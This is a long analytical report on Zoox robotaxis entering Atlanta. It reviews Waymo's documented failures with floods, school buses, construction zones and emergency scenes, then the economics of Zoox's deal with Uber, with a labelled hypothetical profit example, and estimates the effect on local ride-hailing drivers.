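Waymo's cars have a low injury-crash rate, but in Atlanta they have driven into floodwater and past school buses that were letting children off. Such failures rarely hurt anyone, but they matter to parents, fire crews and anyone stuck behind a stranded car. Zoox's robotaxis will face the same hazards.

### The services that came first

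Waymo opened to Uber customers in Atlanta on 24 June 2025, Liedtka reported. By early 2026 it had about 100 cars there, covering some 65 square miles, according to Atlanta magazine's *Atlanta's driverless future is already here*, though the fleet may have grown since. Nationwide, Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

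May Mobility and Lyft started a much smaller pilot in September 2025. Their converted Toyota minivans ran at limited times in and around Midtown, including Inman Park and the Old Fourth Ward, and each had a human driver ready to take the wheel, Smart Cities Dive reported. The companies planned to lengthen the hours and expected the drivers to step in less often over time. It is unclear how far they had got by late 2026. A pilot with drivers on board offers little evidence of how a car copes alone, so most of the useful lessons for Zoox come from Waymo.

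Lee Rogers, who is legally blind and lives in Candler Park, told Atlanta magazine that she now prefers a Waymo to an Uber with a driver, partly because she feels safer and can ride alone. Cator Sparks of Midtown liked Waymo's clean, quiet cars, but one did not detect that new passengers had got in. It blocked the entrance to a car park while Sparks called support.

### Flooded roads

A flooded street is hard for software to judge because the surface of the water hides its depth. A camera image may show only a shiny patch, and lidar pulses can glance off still water without returning to the sensor. If the software stopped for all standing water, the cars would be useless on an ordinary rainy day. Human drivers also misjudge floods, but they may remember which underpass floods or watch how the car in front handles the water.

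On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where they were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

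These limits failed in Atlanta a month later, on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), got stuck three times in one Waymo. The car first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and then got itself out. It got stuck again in the right-hand lane under a bridge near Mechanicsville, while other cars got through shallower water on the left. Knudsen's usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and she finished it in an Uber with a human driver.

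Knudsen said customer service agents had twice reversed the car out of the water. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest manoeuvres but never drive the cars remotely. Both accounts could be honest, since a passenger can't easily tell whether an agent is steering or the software is following a suggestion.

Waymo said that only one of its Atlanta cars needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed. The recovered car was empty. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights.

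A limit triggered by weather warnings offers little protection against a sudden downpour and would offer none against a burst water main. Waymo didn't answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how its cars would respond to a burst main.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service, restored it on 27 May, a week after the storm (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), and promised further software updates. NHTSA (2026) had already told the company that its recall filing did not describe the final remedy, and it is unclear whether Waymo has since supplied a description. Six months after the Atlanta flood, Waymo's main defence against a bad storm was still to pause service. In November, it did so in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026).

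### Stopped school buses

A driver who meets a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out generally has to stop, then wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded away. Waymo had trouble with the waiting. In September 2025, someone in metro Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving along the whole left side of such a bus while students got off on the other. The video prompted a federal inquiry, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA opened it on 17 October.

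Waymo traced the fault to a software release that most of its cars received in mid-September. Its cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", a category that includes school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop correctly for a bus, then drive off because its software treated it as blocking the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations that Waymo linked to this behaviour, and no collisions. By 17 November, Waymo had updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over getting out of its way. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

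That explanation may not cover every case in Atlanta. Atlanta Public Schools counted six passings between May and 11 November 2025, with no injuries, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Any before mid-September must have had another cause.

The fix doesn't seem to have worked well enough either. Waymo said it was confident in the fix and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January 2026, Atlanta's count of illegal passings had risen to nine, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23, some of them after the recall, Education Week (2026) reported. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, then opened its own inquiry into the Austin cases. It is also examining one from 14 January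 that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further query, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Software may not be the whole problem, since one car passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

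A columnist in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) asked whether Waymo was getting a fair hearing, citing a state estimate that about 9,000 Georgians illegally pass stopped school buses every day. WSB-TV's *152 drivers cited for illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports that deputies in Hall County, on the edge of metro Atlanta, cited 152 drivers for this in October 2026. The columnist has a point, but nine passings by a fleet of about 100 cars can't be compared fairly with 9,000 a day across the state without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. A software fault can also put the same mistake into every car at once.

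Local politicians who like the technology were still uneasy. Clint Crowe, a state representative who co-sponsored the 2024 Addy's Law, said he was "a big fan of new technologies" but was shocked by the video, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*. 41NBC's *Georgia leaders call for action* reported that Robb Pitts, the chairman of Fulton County and a longtime supporter of driverless cars, called the footage troubling. Atlanta Public Schools told its bus drivers not to open their doors until any driverless car nearby had stopped completely, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). This probably protects children, but it requires bus drivers to compensate for a fault in the driverless cars.

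### Construction zones and closed lanes

Road works are difficult for driverless cars because the road no longer matches the map. A lane that was open yesterday may be closed by a line of cones, with gaps wide enough to drive through. According to Axios, a Waymo in Atlanta tried to continue along a closed road, stopped only when it detected a police officer in front of it, and eventually turned round.

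Waymo's worst problems with construction came on freeways. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway works in the Phoenix area six times, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Some of the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and others may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault resembles the one with school buses, because in both cases a reasonable aim overrode a more important rule.

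Waymo paused all its freeway rides on 21 May. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 vehicles in the resulting recall. In mid-June the company began installing software to detect and avoid construction zones, according to a copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo later resumed freeway rides.

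The problem then returned. According to Rivers, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. A day later, one of its cars tried to overtake police slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It also recalled its whole fleet. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

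Waymo's freeway pause may have made little difference in Atlanta. Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, listed San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami as the cities with freeway routes in May. Zoox's service area is small, so it may not need freeways at first either. But it will encounter closed lanes on ordinary streets, and Waymo's experience suggests that one software update may not be enough to handle them.

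### Police and fire crews

At an emergency scene, the usual traffic rules can change within minutes. An officer may wave cars through a red light or hold them at a green one, and firefighters may run a hose across the road without putting out cones. A confused human driver can ask what to do, but a driverless car has to interpret the scene itself or wait for advice from remote staff.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or cones, according to Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026). Morrison promised to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He wrote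 that a vehicle that can't deal safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

The letter asked for quick action but set no test that a car must pass. Later that month, Morrison told Reuters, in remarks carried by Claims Journal, that NHTSA would use its full enforcement powers if the problems continued. The problems continued at least at Waymo, whose car tried to pass the rolling roadblock four months after the letter. In November the company also recalled its fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed that fault with a software update when it filed the recall, according to Rivers, but it is too early to tell whether the update works.

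It is unclear how often Atlanta's police and fire crews have had trouble with driverless cars. Zoox recalled its robotaxis eight days after the letter because they might not detect heavy smoke.

### What Zoox has disclosed about these hazards

Zoox has disclosed more about emergencies than about floods or school buses, through its guides for police, firefighters and tow crews. These guides help only crews who have read them, so training matters. It is unclear whether Atlanta's crews have practised with the vehicle or were included in Zoox's usual early talks with local officials.

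Zoox's federal exemption bans driving in adverse weather, but the ban works only if Zoox anticipates a storm or can get its cars to safety once the rain starts. Knudsen's Waymo was trying to get to safety when it pulled into the flooded car park. A Zoox caught in the same storm would be harder to recover than the Waymo, because nobody could climb in and drive it away. Zoox's 18 months of testing in Atlanta may have included only a few storms as sudden as the one in May.

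| Hazard | What Zoox has disclosed or has to do | What is unclear in Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | Keep its cars off the road in adverse weather | How much rain stops the service, and what happens to trips already under way |
| School buses | Report citations for moving violations to NHTSA each month | How reliably the robotaxi stops for a bus and stays stopped |
| Closed roads | Report unexpected lane departures and inappropriate stops | Whether the city tells Zoox about closures in advance |
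| Emergency scenes | Provide guides for emergency crews and keep trained remote staff available | Whether local crews have had training, and how fast Zoox's field staff can reach a stranded car |

Zoox's earlier experience may be least useful for handling school buses. Many of its driverless miles come from the Las Vegas Strip, where school buses are probably less common than in Home Park. Its test cars have had more time to encounter them in Atlanta, but with a safety driver on board.

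### How residents can tell whether Zoox copes

With only a few robotaxis on the road, a quiet month means little. These signs will become more informative as the fleet grows:

- In a sudden storm, the robotaxis leave the streets before the underpasses flood, and none has to be towed out of the water.
- Atlanta Public Schools keeps checking its stop-arm cameras and finds no Zoox passing a stopped bus. The district would need to count each company's cars separately.
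- When a street closes for road works, the robotaxis avoid it from the first day.
- A robotaxi that stops in a lane moves again within a couple of minutes.
- Atlanta's police and fire departments confirm that they have trained with the vehicle and can reach Zoox quickly.
- When Zoox says it has fixed a fault, the same thing doesn't happen again.

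## Finding passengers through Zoox's app and through Uber

A robotaxi will lose money if it spends most of the day empty, even if it copes with Atlanta's storms and school buses, because much of its cost is the same however many passengers it carries. The operator therefore needs high utilisation, meaning that paying passengers are on board for a large share of the car's available time or distance. In Las Vegas, Zoox sells rides in its own app and, since 16 November 2026, has also taken passengers from Uber, but in Atlanta it has only its own app.

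### Own app, marketplace or both

Uber runs a ride-hailing marketplace, an app that matches passengers with vehicles run by many companies or drivers. A robotaxi operator can join such a marketplace, rely on its own app, or do both.

| | Own app only | Marketplace only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the passengers | The operator | The marketplace | Each finds some |
| What the operator keeps of a fare | All of it | What is left after commission | Depends on which app the passenger used |
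| Can passengers insist on that operator's car? | Yes | Usually not | Only in the operator's app |
| Example | Waymo in San Francisco | Waymo in Atlanta, until 2028 | Zoox in Las Vegas |

When a new app has only a few cars on the road, passengers wait a long time and some go back to Uber, which leaves the operator little reason to add cars. A marketplace like Uber avoids this problem because it already has passengers. Uber had 215 million monthly users and handled 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That is about 45 million trips a day worldwide, including deliveries.

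### What Zoox and Uber have agreed

Zoox and Uber announced a partnership on 11 March 2026 under which Uber customers may get a Zoox on eligible trips. Zoox also continues to offer rides in its own app.

The Las Vegas start was delayed from summer to November, at least partly because Zoox had to wait for federal permission to charge fares. The Los Angeles start was due by mid-2027, but Technopolis News and Kommersant now give only the year.

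Technopolis News reported that Nevada's Transportation Authority has approved up to 1,000 robotaxis in Clark County under Uber's partnerships with Zoox and Motional, a subsidiary of the carmaker Hyundai. Zoox has only about 100 robotaxis across all its cities, so its fleet size will limit the service long before the permit does.

Uber cleans or repairs cars for some of its other robotaxi partners, but it won't do so for Zoox in Las Vegas. Zoox runs its own depots and controls nearly everything else about its service, as Axios noted. The deal doesn't change that, because Uber only supplies some of the passengers.

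The two companies also signed a multi-year deal with MGM Resorts, which owns several large casino hotels in Las Vegas. They will work on pickup points and signs to help guests find the cars. This could matter as much as the app, because a visitor who can't find the right door of a huge hotel may take an ordinary taxi instead.

### How a passenger gets a Zoox

When someone in Las Vegas orders an UberX, Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric or Wait & Save trip, Uber may assign a Zoox if both ends of the trip are inside Zoox's service area and one of its cars is free nearby. The customer can't order a Zoox directly through Uber.

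Turning on autonomous rides in the Uber app's ride preferences improves the odds of getting a Zoox but doesn't guarantee one. Motional removed the human operators from its Uber service in Las Vegas on 2 December, according to Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. A customer there who has the setting on may get either company's car, or a human driver if neither company has a car close enough.

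Customers can also refuse a robotaxi. In its instructions for Motional's service, Uber promises to notify customers each time it assigns them a robotaxi and to let them switch to an ordinary ride. Zoox's passengers probably get the same choice, since the two services share the preference setting and most of the ride types.

A Zoox ride booked through Uber costs the same as an ordinary Uber trip. Booking through Zoox's own app seems to be slightly more expensive. *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, a post on the local blog Las Vegas Then and Now, describes Zoox's prices as "a hair higher" than Uber's, which agrees with what TechSpot found in September. Passengers who don't mind which car arrives can therefore sometimes ride in a Zoox for less by booking through Uber. Ride-hailing prices change with demand, so the gap won't always be there.

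Only passengers who book through Zoox's app can be certain of getting a Zoox, and only they can choose the lights and sounds that will identify their car at a crowded pickup point. Zoox's cars can recognise a returning passenger's phone and connect to it, but it is unclear whether this works for people who book through Uber.

Uber plans to add a separate option for driverless rides. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in November that it would come "as availability and reliability improve". The option would help people who want a driverless car, but Zoox would still compete with Motional for those riders.

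### What the companies haven't disclosed

The most important missing number is Uber's share of each fare. Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026) reported in March that the companies hadn't disclosed how they would split the revenue, and they don't seem to have done so since. Uber may take a percentage, as it does with drivers, or pay Zoox a fixed amount for each trip or each hour a car is available. Zoox would lose money on a quiet day if Uber took a percentage, while Uber would bear that loss if it paid by the hour.

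Several other terms also seem to be unpublished:

- how long the "multiyear" agreement lasts and how either side can end it
- how many cars Zoox has to offer Uber, and at what times of day
- whether Zoox can see who its Uber passengers are and contact them afterwards
- whether Zoox may also join Lyft
- how Uber chooses between a Zoox, a Motional and a human driver when all three are nearby

How Uber chooses which car to send could decide how much Zoox gains from the deal. Uber could favour the car that reaches the customer first, or the one that leaves Uber with the most money.

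### How Uber went from building cars to signing partners

According to Singh, Uber once tried to develop its own self-driving technology because it believed it had to own the software to survive. It sold the unit doing this work, Advanced Technologies Group, in 2020 (Torres, 2026, *Uber and Waymo End Their Phoenix Robotaxi Partnership*). It now wants other companies to compete to supply the cars while it handles booking, dispatch and payment.

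Uber had more than 20 autonomous partnerships in March 2026, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, and more than 30 by November. The total includes makers of delivery robots and drones, as well as partners that haven't started a commercial service, so it is a poor guide to how many robotaxis customers can ride in. Uber expects to have more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Waymo already has about twice that many.

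Uber is also putting its own money into vehicles. On a November 2025 earnings call, its chief financial officer said that Uber would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to establish the economics of robotaxi fleets, according to Platform Aeronaut's summary, *Uber (UBER)*. The vehicle numbers Smart Cities Dive reported after an August 2026 call show how much of that investment is still to come.

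| Vehicles | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid electric cars with self-driving technology | Up to 20,000 | Planned, with the first rides due in California in 2026 |
| Rivian robotaxis | 10,000 | Ordered, for use from 2028 |
| Further Rivian robotaxis | Up to 40,000 | An option that Uber may or may not take up |

Only the 10,000 Rivians are a firm order. At an assumed price of $60,000 each, they would cost $600 million, and the optional 40,000 would cost another $2.4 billion. Uber's partners or lenders may pay for some of the vehicles.

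It is harder to tell how much Uber has already spent on robotaxis, because it doesn't seem to publish a running total. In the third quarter of 2026, it recorded a $476 million loss on its equity stakes in other companies. That figure can't be read as the cost of Uber's robotaxi strategy, because it reflects a fall in the value of the stakes rather than money Uber paid out that quarter, and secwatch.observer doesn't break it down by company.

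These orders make Uber a less neutral marketplace. Once it has paid for thousands of Lucids and Rivians, it will lose money whenever they are idle, so it will have a reason to fill them before it sends a passenger to Zoox. This conflict may first appear in Los Angeles, where Uber plans to have both Lucid and Zoox cars.

### The case for joining a marketplace

Uber's main argument is that it can keep a robotaxi busy. A car in Zoox's app can serve only people who have that app and think of opening it. If the car is also on Uber, a much larger group of riders can fill the gaps between those trips. This is especially useful in Las Vegas, where many passengers are visitors who already have Uber and won't install another app for a weekend. The advantage would be smaller among Atlanta commuters, who could use Zoox every week.

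Human drivers also make it easier to run a small fleet. Suppose a district has 60 ride requests in the busiest hour of Saturday night and ten in an ordinary weekday hour, and each car can complete two trips an hour. An operator relying on its own app would need 30 cars to serve everyone on Saturday, and 25 of them would sit idle on the weekday. On Uber, it could run five or ten cars that are nearly always busy and leave the rest of Saturday's passengers to human drivers. This works only if enough people still find driving worthwhile, which depends on what they can earn during the rest of the week.

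Zoox must keep its cars off the road in bad weather, so passengers who rely on its app can't get a ride in a heavy storm. Uber customers can still get a car with a human driver, although probably at a higher price.

A marketplace also reduces the cost of winning passengers. An operator on its own has to pay for advertising, discounts or free rides before people get used to its app. Zoox's long waitlist shows that many people want to try a free ride, but the company knows much less about how many will regularly pay to ride.

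### The case against

Zoox pays Uber a commission on every trip booked through Uber, including trips by people who would have used Zoox's own app anyway. It may lose more of those people over time, because a regular passenger who learns that the same car is sometimes slightly cheaper on Uber has little reason to keep both apps.

Zoox also risks losing its relationship with passengers. Uber sets the price, handles the payment and can offer the same person a Motional car next time. If Uber raised its commission after most of Zoox's passengers had switched to Uber's app, Zoox would find it hard to leave. Keeping its own app gives Zoox some protection, but only if people keep using it.

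Uber faces the opposite problem. A robotaxi company may join while it is small and leave once enough people know its name, in which case Uber would have helped build a competitor. Quartz described the Zoox deal as part of Uber's effort to become the main distribution channel for driverless cars. That position would be worth much less if riders could book the most popular cars elsewhere.

### How both arguments apply to Waymo

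Waymo has tried all three arrangements. In 2023 it agreed to put some of its cars on Uber in Phoenix, where it already had its own app. In Austin and Atlanta it chose to offer rides only through Uber. The companies announced that Uber would clean and repair the cars and run the depots, while Waymo would remain responsible for the driving technology. Almost everywhere else, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo has relied on its own app.

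Uber and Waymo's partnership had about 100 driverless cars in Austin less than four months after it started there, according to Fortune (2025). Uber told a UBS investor conference in 2025 that Waymo's cars on its app were busier than 99.9 percent of its drivers, according to a machine-generated summary by Platform Aeronaut.

That comparison is weak evidence for the marketplace, because many Uber drivers work a few hours a week and even full-time drivers have to sleep. A robotaxi that is available for most of the day should complete more trips per day than nearly all of them, even if it waits longer between trips. A better test would compare Waymo's cars in Atlanta with its cars in a similar city where it uses its own app. Neither company seems to have published those numbers.

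Waymo and Uber have since ended their Phoenix arrangement. Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*, reported the split on 29 June 2026, although the Financial Times dates it to May, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber played down the arrangement as a limited pilot with apparently little more than ten vehicles, according to the Chinese outlet 界面's *优步与Waymo结束凤凰城Robotaxi合作，优步将另寻自动驾驶合作伙伴* (2026). A pilot that small can't have made much difference to either company's income. But Waymo could find Phoenix passengers through both its own app and Uber, as Zoox now can in Las Vegas, and after three years it kept only its own app.

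In July 2026 Waymo notified Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber's shares fell more than 4 percent that day, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026). Uber told TTNews that the notice was for a launch "alongside their existing deployment with Uber" (*Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*), though some headlines described a complete break. Waymo's current cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract ends, and Uber would like to keep them after that.

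The Financial Times reported that Waymo had discussed leaving its agreements with Uber altogether, according to *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026). That report and most of the details about why the two companies fell out rely on unnamed sources. Waymo reportedly disliked how Uber cleaned and routed its cars. Uber complained that cars suddenly became unavailable, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Waymo may end Uber robotaxi alliance, FT reports*. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that Uber was also unhappy with the financial terms and with cars going offline in bad weather, when more people want rides.

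In May, several Waymos blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta. Sources quoted by CleanTechnica blamed Uber's dispatch system, not Waymo's driving software. If they are right, the residents had no way of knowing which company to complain to. Faults can be harder to trace and fix when two companies share the work.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave a simpler reason in a November Bloomberg interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). She said Waymo now wanted its own relationship with its passengers. It had worked with partners early on because it lacked scale, but Mawakana called it "a little bit of a crapshoot" whether customers would get a Waymo.

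Waymo's experience supports both arguments, at different times. Uber helped it start in two new cities, but Waymo no longer needed that help once it was well known. After Atlanta, it opened in six more cities with its own app and announced no new ones on Uber. It now provides more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, which shows that a robotaxi company can fill its cars without making Uber its main source of passengers.

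Zoox is much closer to where Waymo started, so Uber's passengers are probably worth the commission for now. It has avoided two causes of Waymo's dispute by keeping its own app from the start and cleaning its own cars. But its passengers on Uber face the same uncertainty that Mawakana complained about. Zoox also insists on controlling its own factory and depots, so if it grows, it will probably follow Waymo rather than leave its customers to Uber for good.

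### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A robotaxi costs $150 a day to keep in service, plus $4 for each trip. The average fare is $15, and Uber takes 25 percent of the fares it brings in.

On its own app, the car completes 12 trips a day. It takes $180 in fares and costs $198, so it loses $18.

Uber then fills some of the idle time with eight more trips. Zoox keeps $11.25 of each fare and spends $4 on the trip, which leaves $7.25. The eight trips together add $58, which turns the loss of $18 into a gain of $40.

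If six of the original 12 passengers notice that they can get the same car through Uber and switch, the car still makes 20 trips. But Zoox now pays a $3.75 commission on each of those six trips, which used to be commission-free. That costs Zoox $22.50 and cuts its gain to $17.50.

| | Zoox app trips | Uber trips | Fares after commission | Costs | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own app only | 12 | 0 | $180.00 | $198 | Loss of $18.00 |
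| Uber adds eight passengers | 12 | 8 | $270.00 | $230 | Gain of $40.00 |
| Six regulars also switch | 6 | 14 | $247.50 | $230 | Gain of $17.50 |
| All 12 regulars switch | 0 | 20 | $225.00 | $230 | Loss of $5.00 |

Even in the last row, Zoox does better than it would with no Uber passengers. Each new passenger adds $7.25 and each regular who switches to Uber costs $3.75, so one new passenger makes up for almost two who switch. Uber leaves Zoox worse off in this example only if it brings in very few new passengers.

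The result also depends on Uber's commission. If six regulars switch, the gain disappears when Uber takes a third of each fare instead of a quarter. If no regulars switch, Zoox still breaks even at a commission of about 58 percent. Zoox therefore has good reason to care who its Uber passengers are, because the commission is worth paying only for new customers.

The example assumes that the car has time for eight more trips, which it may not have in a busy hour. An Uber passenger who takes the place of someone who requested a ride in Zoox's app costs Zoox $3.75 and brings in no extra revenue. Zoox would do best to offer its cars to Uber in quiet hours and keep them for its own customers on Saturday night, but that is probably when Uber wants them most too.

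Zoox could also try to find the eight passengers itself. Each would be worth $11 in its own app instead of $7.25, so Zoox would make more money if advertising and discounts cost less than $3.75 a trip.

### How realistic the numbers are

Public figures can check some of these inputs, though none of them comes from the Zoox agreement.

| Input | Example | Nearest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | $15 | About $14.60, Uber's average across rides and deliveries worldwide |
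| Commission | 25 percent | Uber's revenue is about 25 percent of the value of its bookings |
| Trips per car per day | 12 to 20 | About 18 for Waymo |
| Fixed cost per day | $150 | None for Zoox |
| Cost per trip | $4 | None for Zoox |

The first two come from dividing Uber's totals for the third quarter of 2026: $59.8 billion in bookings, 4.1 billion trips and $14.8 billion in revenue. They match the example closely, but partly by luck, since the totals mix taxi rides with meals and freight. Uber may also offer a robotaxi company better terms than a driver gets, especially after losing exclusivity with Waymo.

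Waymo's figure of 18 daily trips per car comes from dividing 500,000 trips a week by seven days and by its roughly 4,000 cars, including those charging or under repair. Zoox's cars may have been even busier while rides were free. Between late March and early August, Zoox carried up to 4,800 people a day, or about 46 for each of 105 cars. If two people shared each trip on average, that is 23 trips per car a day. Demand for free rides is a poor guide to demand at $15, so Zoox's numbers since August would be much more useful.

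The fixed cost is the weakest input, because neither Zoox nor Uber seems to have published a daily cost per robotaxi. At $150 a day, it comes to about $274,000 over five years, which has to cover the car, charging equipment, depot, insurance, remote staff and field staff. That might be enough for a large, mature fleet, but it is certainly far too low for Zoox today, since the company had about thirty employees for every vehicle.

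It also leaves out most of the cost of developing the technology. Jesse Levinson told Axios that Zoox would spend "double-digit billions" on scaling it up, which means at least $10 billion. Zoox hopes to build 10,000 cars a year someday. If $10 billion were spread over one year's output at that rate, it would come to $1 million per car, or about $550 a day if each car lasts five years. At $11 a trip, a car would need 50 trips a day to earn that back. If the money were spread over five years' output, each car would need only about 10 trips a day, so Zoox would probably have to keep building at that rate for years for the investment to pay off.

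The example can therefore show whether Uber improves a car's daily result, but not whether Zoox is a good business. A company in Zoox's position can sensibly accept passengers who bring in $7.25 each even if it is losing a lot of money overall.

### What would put Zoox on Uber in Atlanta

Waymo's exclusive contract with Uber is the biggest obstacle to offering Zoox rides through Uber in Atlanta. Uber's spokesperson told TTNews that the end of Waymo's exclusivity would "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities", and that Uber would be ready to bring them in. This suggests that Uber can't offer Zoox in Atlanta before January 2028 unless Waymo agrees to change the terms or leaves early.

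Zoox and Uber would also have to extend their agreement, which so far covers only Las Vegas and Los Angeles. Uber's need for Zoox will depend on Waymo. If Waymo's cars leave Uber in May 2028, Uber will have no driverless cars in Atlanta unless it has found another supplier. If Waymo's cars stay, Zoox would compete with a much larger fleet for the same customers. Uber's own Rivians could also arrive in 2028, although it is unclear whether any will go to Atlanta.

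Zoox would also need enough cars to serve both apps, and a federal exemption or new rules that let it keep expanding after July 2028. In Las Vegas, it started taking Uber passengers about three months after it began charging fares. Paid rides in Atlanta seem likely to begin between early 2028 and mid-2029, so the same gap would put Zoox on Uber there between spring 2028 and autumn 2029.

If Zoox needs a Georgia for-hire licence, it could conceivably collect its first Atlanta fares through Uber while it gets a licence for its own app. That would reverse the order it followed in Las Vegas and make it dependent on Uber from the start.

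The Los Angeles launch should give Atlantans some idea of what to expect. If Zoox joins Uber there by mid-2027 and many riders still use its own app, the two companies will have a good reason to repeat the arrangement in Atlanta. If Zoox delays the launch or keeps most of its cars for its own customers, it has probably decided that it can do without Uber sooner than Waymo did.

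## Estimating the effect on drivers' work

Human drivers still carry nearly all of Atlanta's ride-hailing passengers, and each new robotaxi competes with them. The work they lose can be estimated by multiplying the number of paid rides each day by the share that robotaxis carry. Trips that would not otherwise have gone to a human driver are then subtracted, such as Zoox rides taken out of curiosity or instead of walking.

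### How many trips and drivers there are

Neither Uber nor Lyft seems to publish a count of trips in metropolitan Atlanta, but revenue from a Georgia tax allows a rough estimate. The state charges a small fee on rides by ride-hailing car, taxi or limousine and puts the money into a transit fund. The Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget lists $38.0 million for the fund in fiscal 2026. The *AFY 2026 and FY 2027 Budget Summary* (2026) from ACCG, Georgia's association of county governments, reports that the 2027 budget adds $3.9 million. The Georgia Department of Revenue set the fee at $0.62 a trip from April 2025. Dividing the two budgets by that fee gives 61 million and 68 million trips a year, or about 168,000 to 185,000 a day.

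This estimate could be somewhat too high or too low. The fee is halved for shared rides, so the true number may be higher. But the fee also applies when a passenger pays for a ride that never takes place, according to the legal text in PocketLaw's *Definitions*, so the true number may instead be lower. The budgets may also be out of date. The Georgia House Budget and Research Office's *HB 974 Track Sheet FY2027* (2026) bases another trust fund's 2027 budget on taxes collected in fiscal 2025. If the transit fund works the same way, the higher estimate describes the year just before Waymo opened in Atlanta.

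The companies report their trips by county every quarter, but state law keeps the reports confidential (FindLaw, *Georgia Code Title 48*, 2024), so metropolitan Atlanta's share of the state's trips is a guess. The area would have about 140,000 trips a day if its share were 80 percent, or about 106,000 if it were 60 percent.

There doesn't seem to be a public count of the area's drivers either. Digital Journal cites a report of 1.3 million ride-hailing drivers and 200,000 taxi drivers nationwide. Metropolitan Atlanta has just under 2 percent of the US population, so a proportional share would be roughly 24,000 ride-hailing drivers and 4,000 taxi drivers. At two trips an hour, 140,000 daily trips take 70,000 hours of work. Those 28,000 drivers would average 2.5 hours a day, which is plausible because many drive part-time.

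### How much of the market robotaxis have

Waymo's cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). By the end of June the total was 8.6 million, so they drove about 35,000 miles a day that spring. Waymo had 100 or so cars early in the year, but almost certainly had more by then, because 100 cars would each have had to average 350 miles a day. If each trip took eight miles, including the empty drive to the passenger, Waymo was making about 4,400 trips a day, or 3 percent of the metropolitan total.

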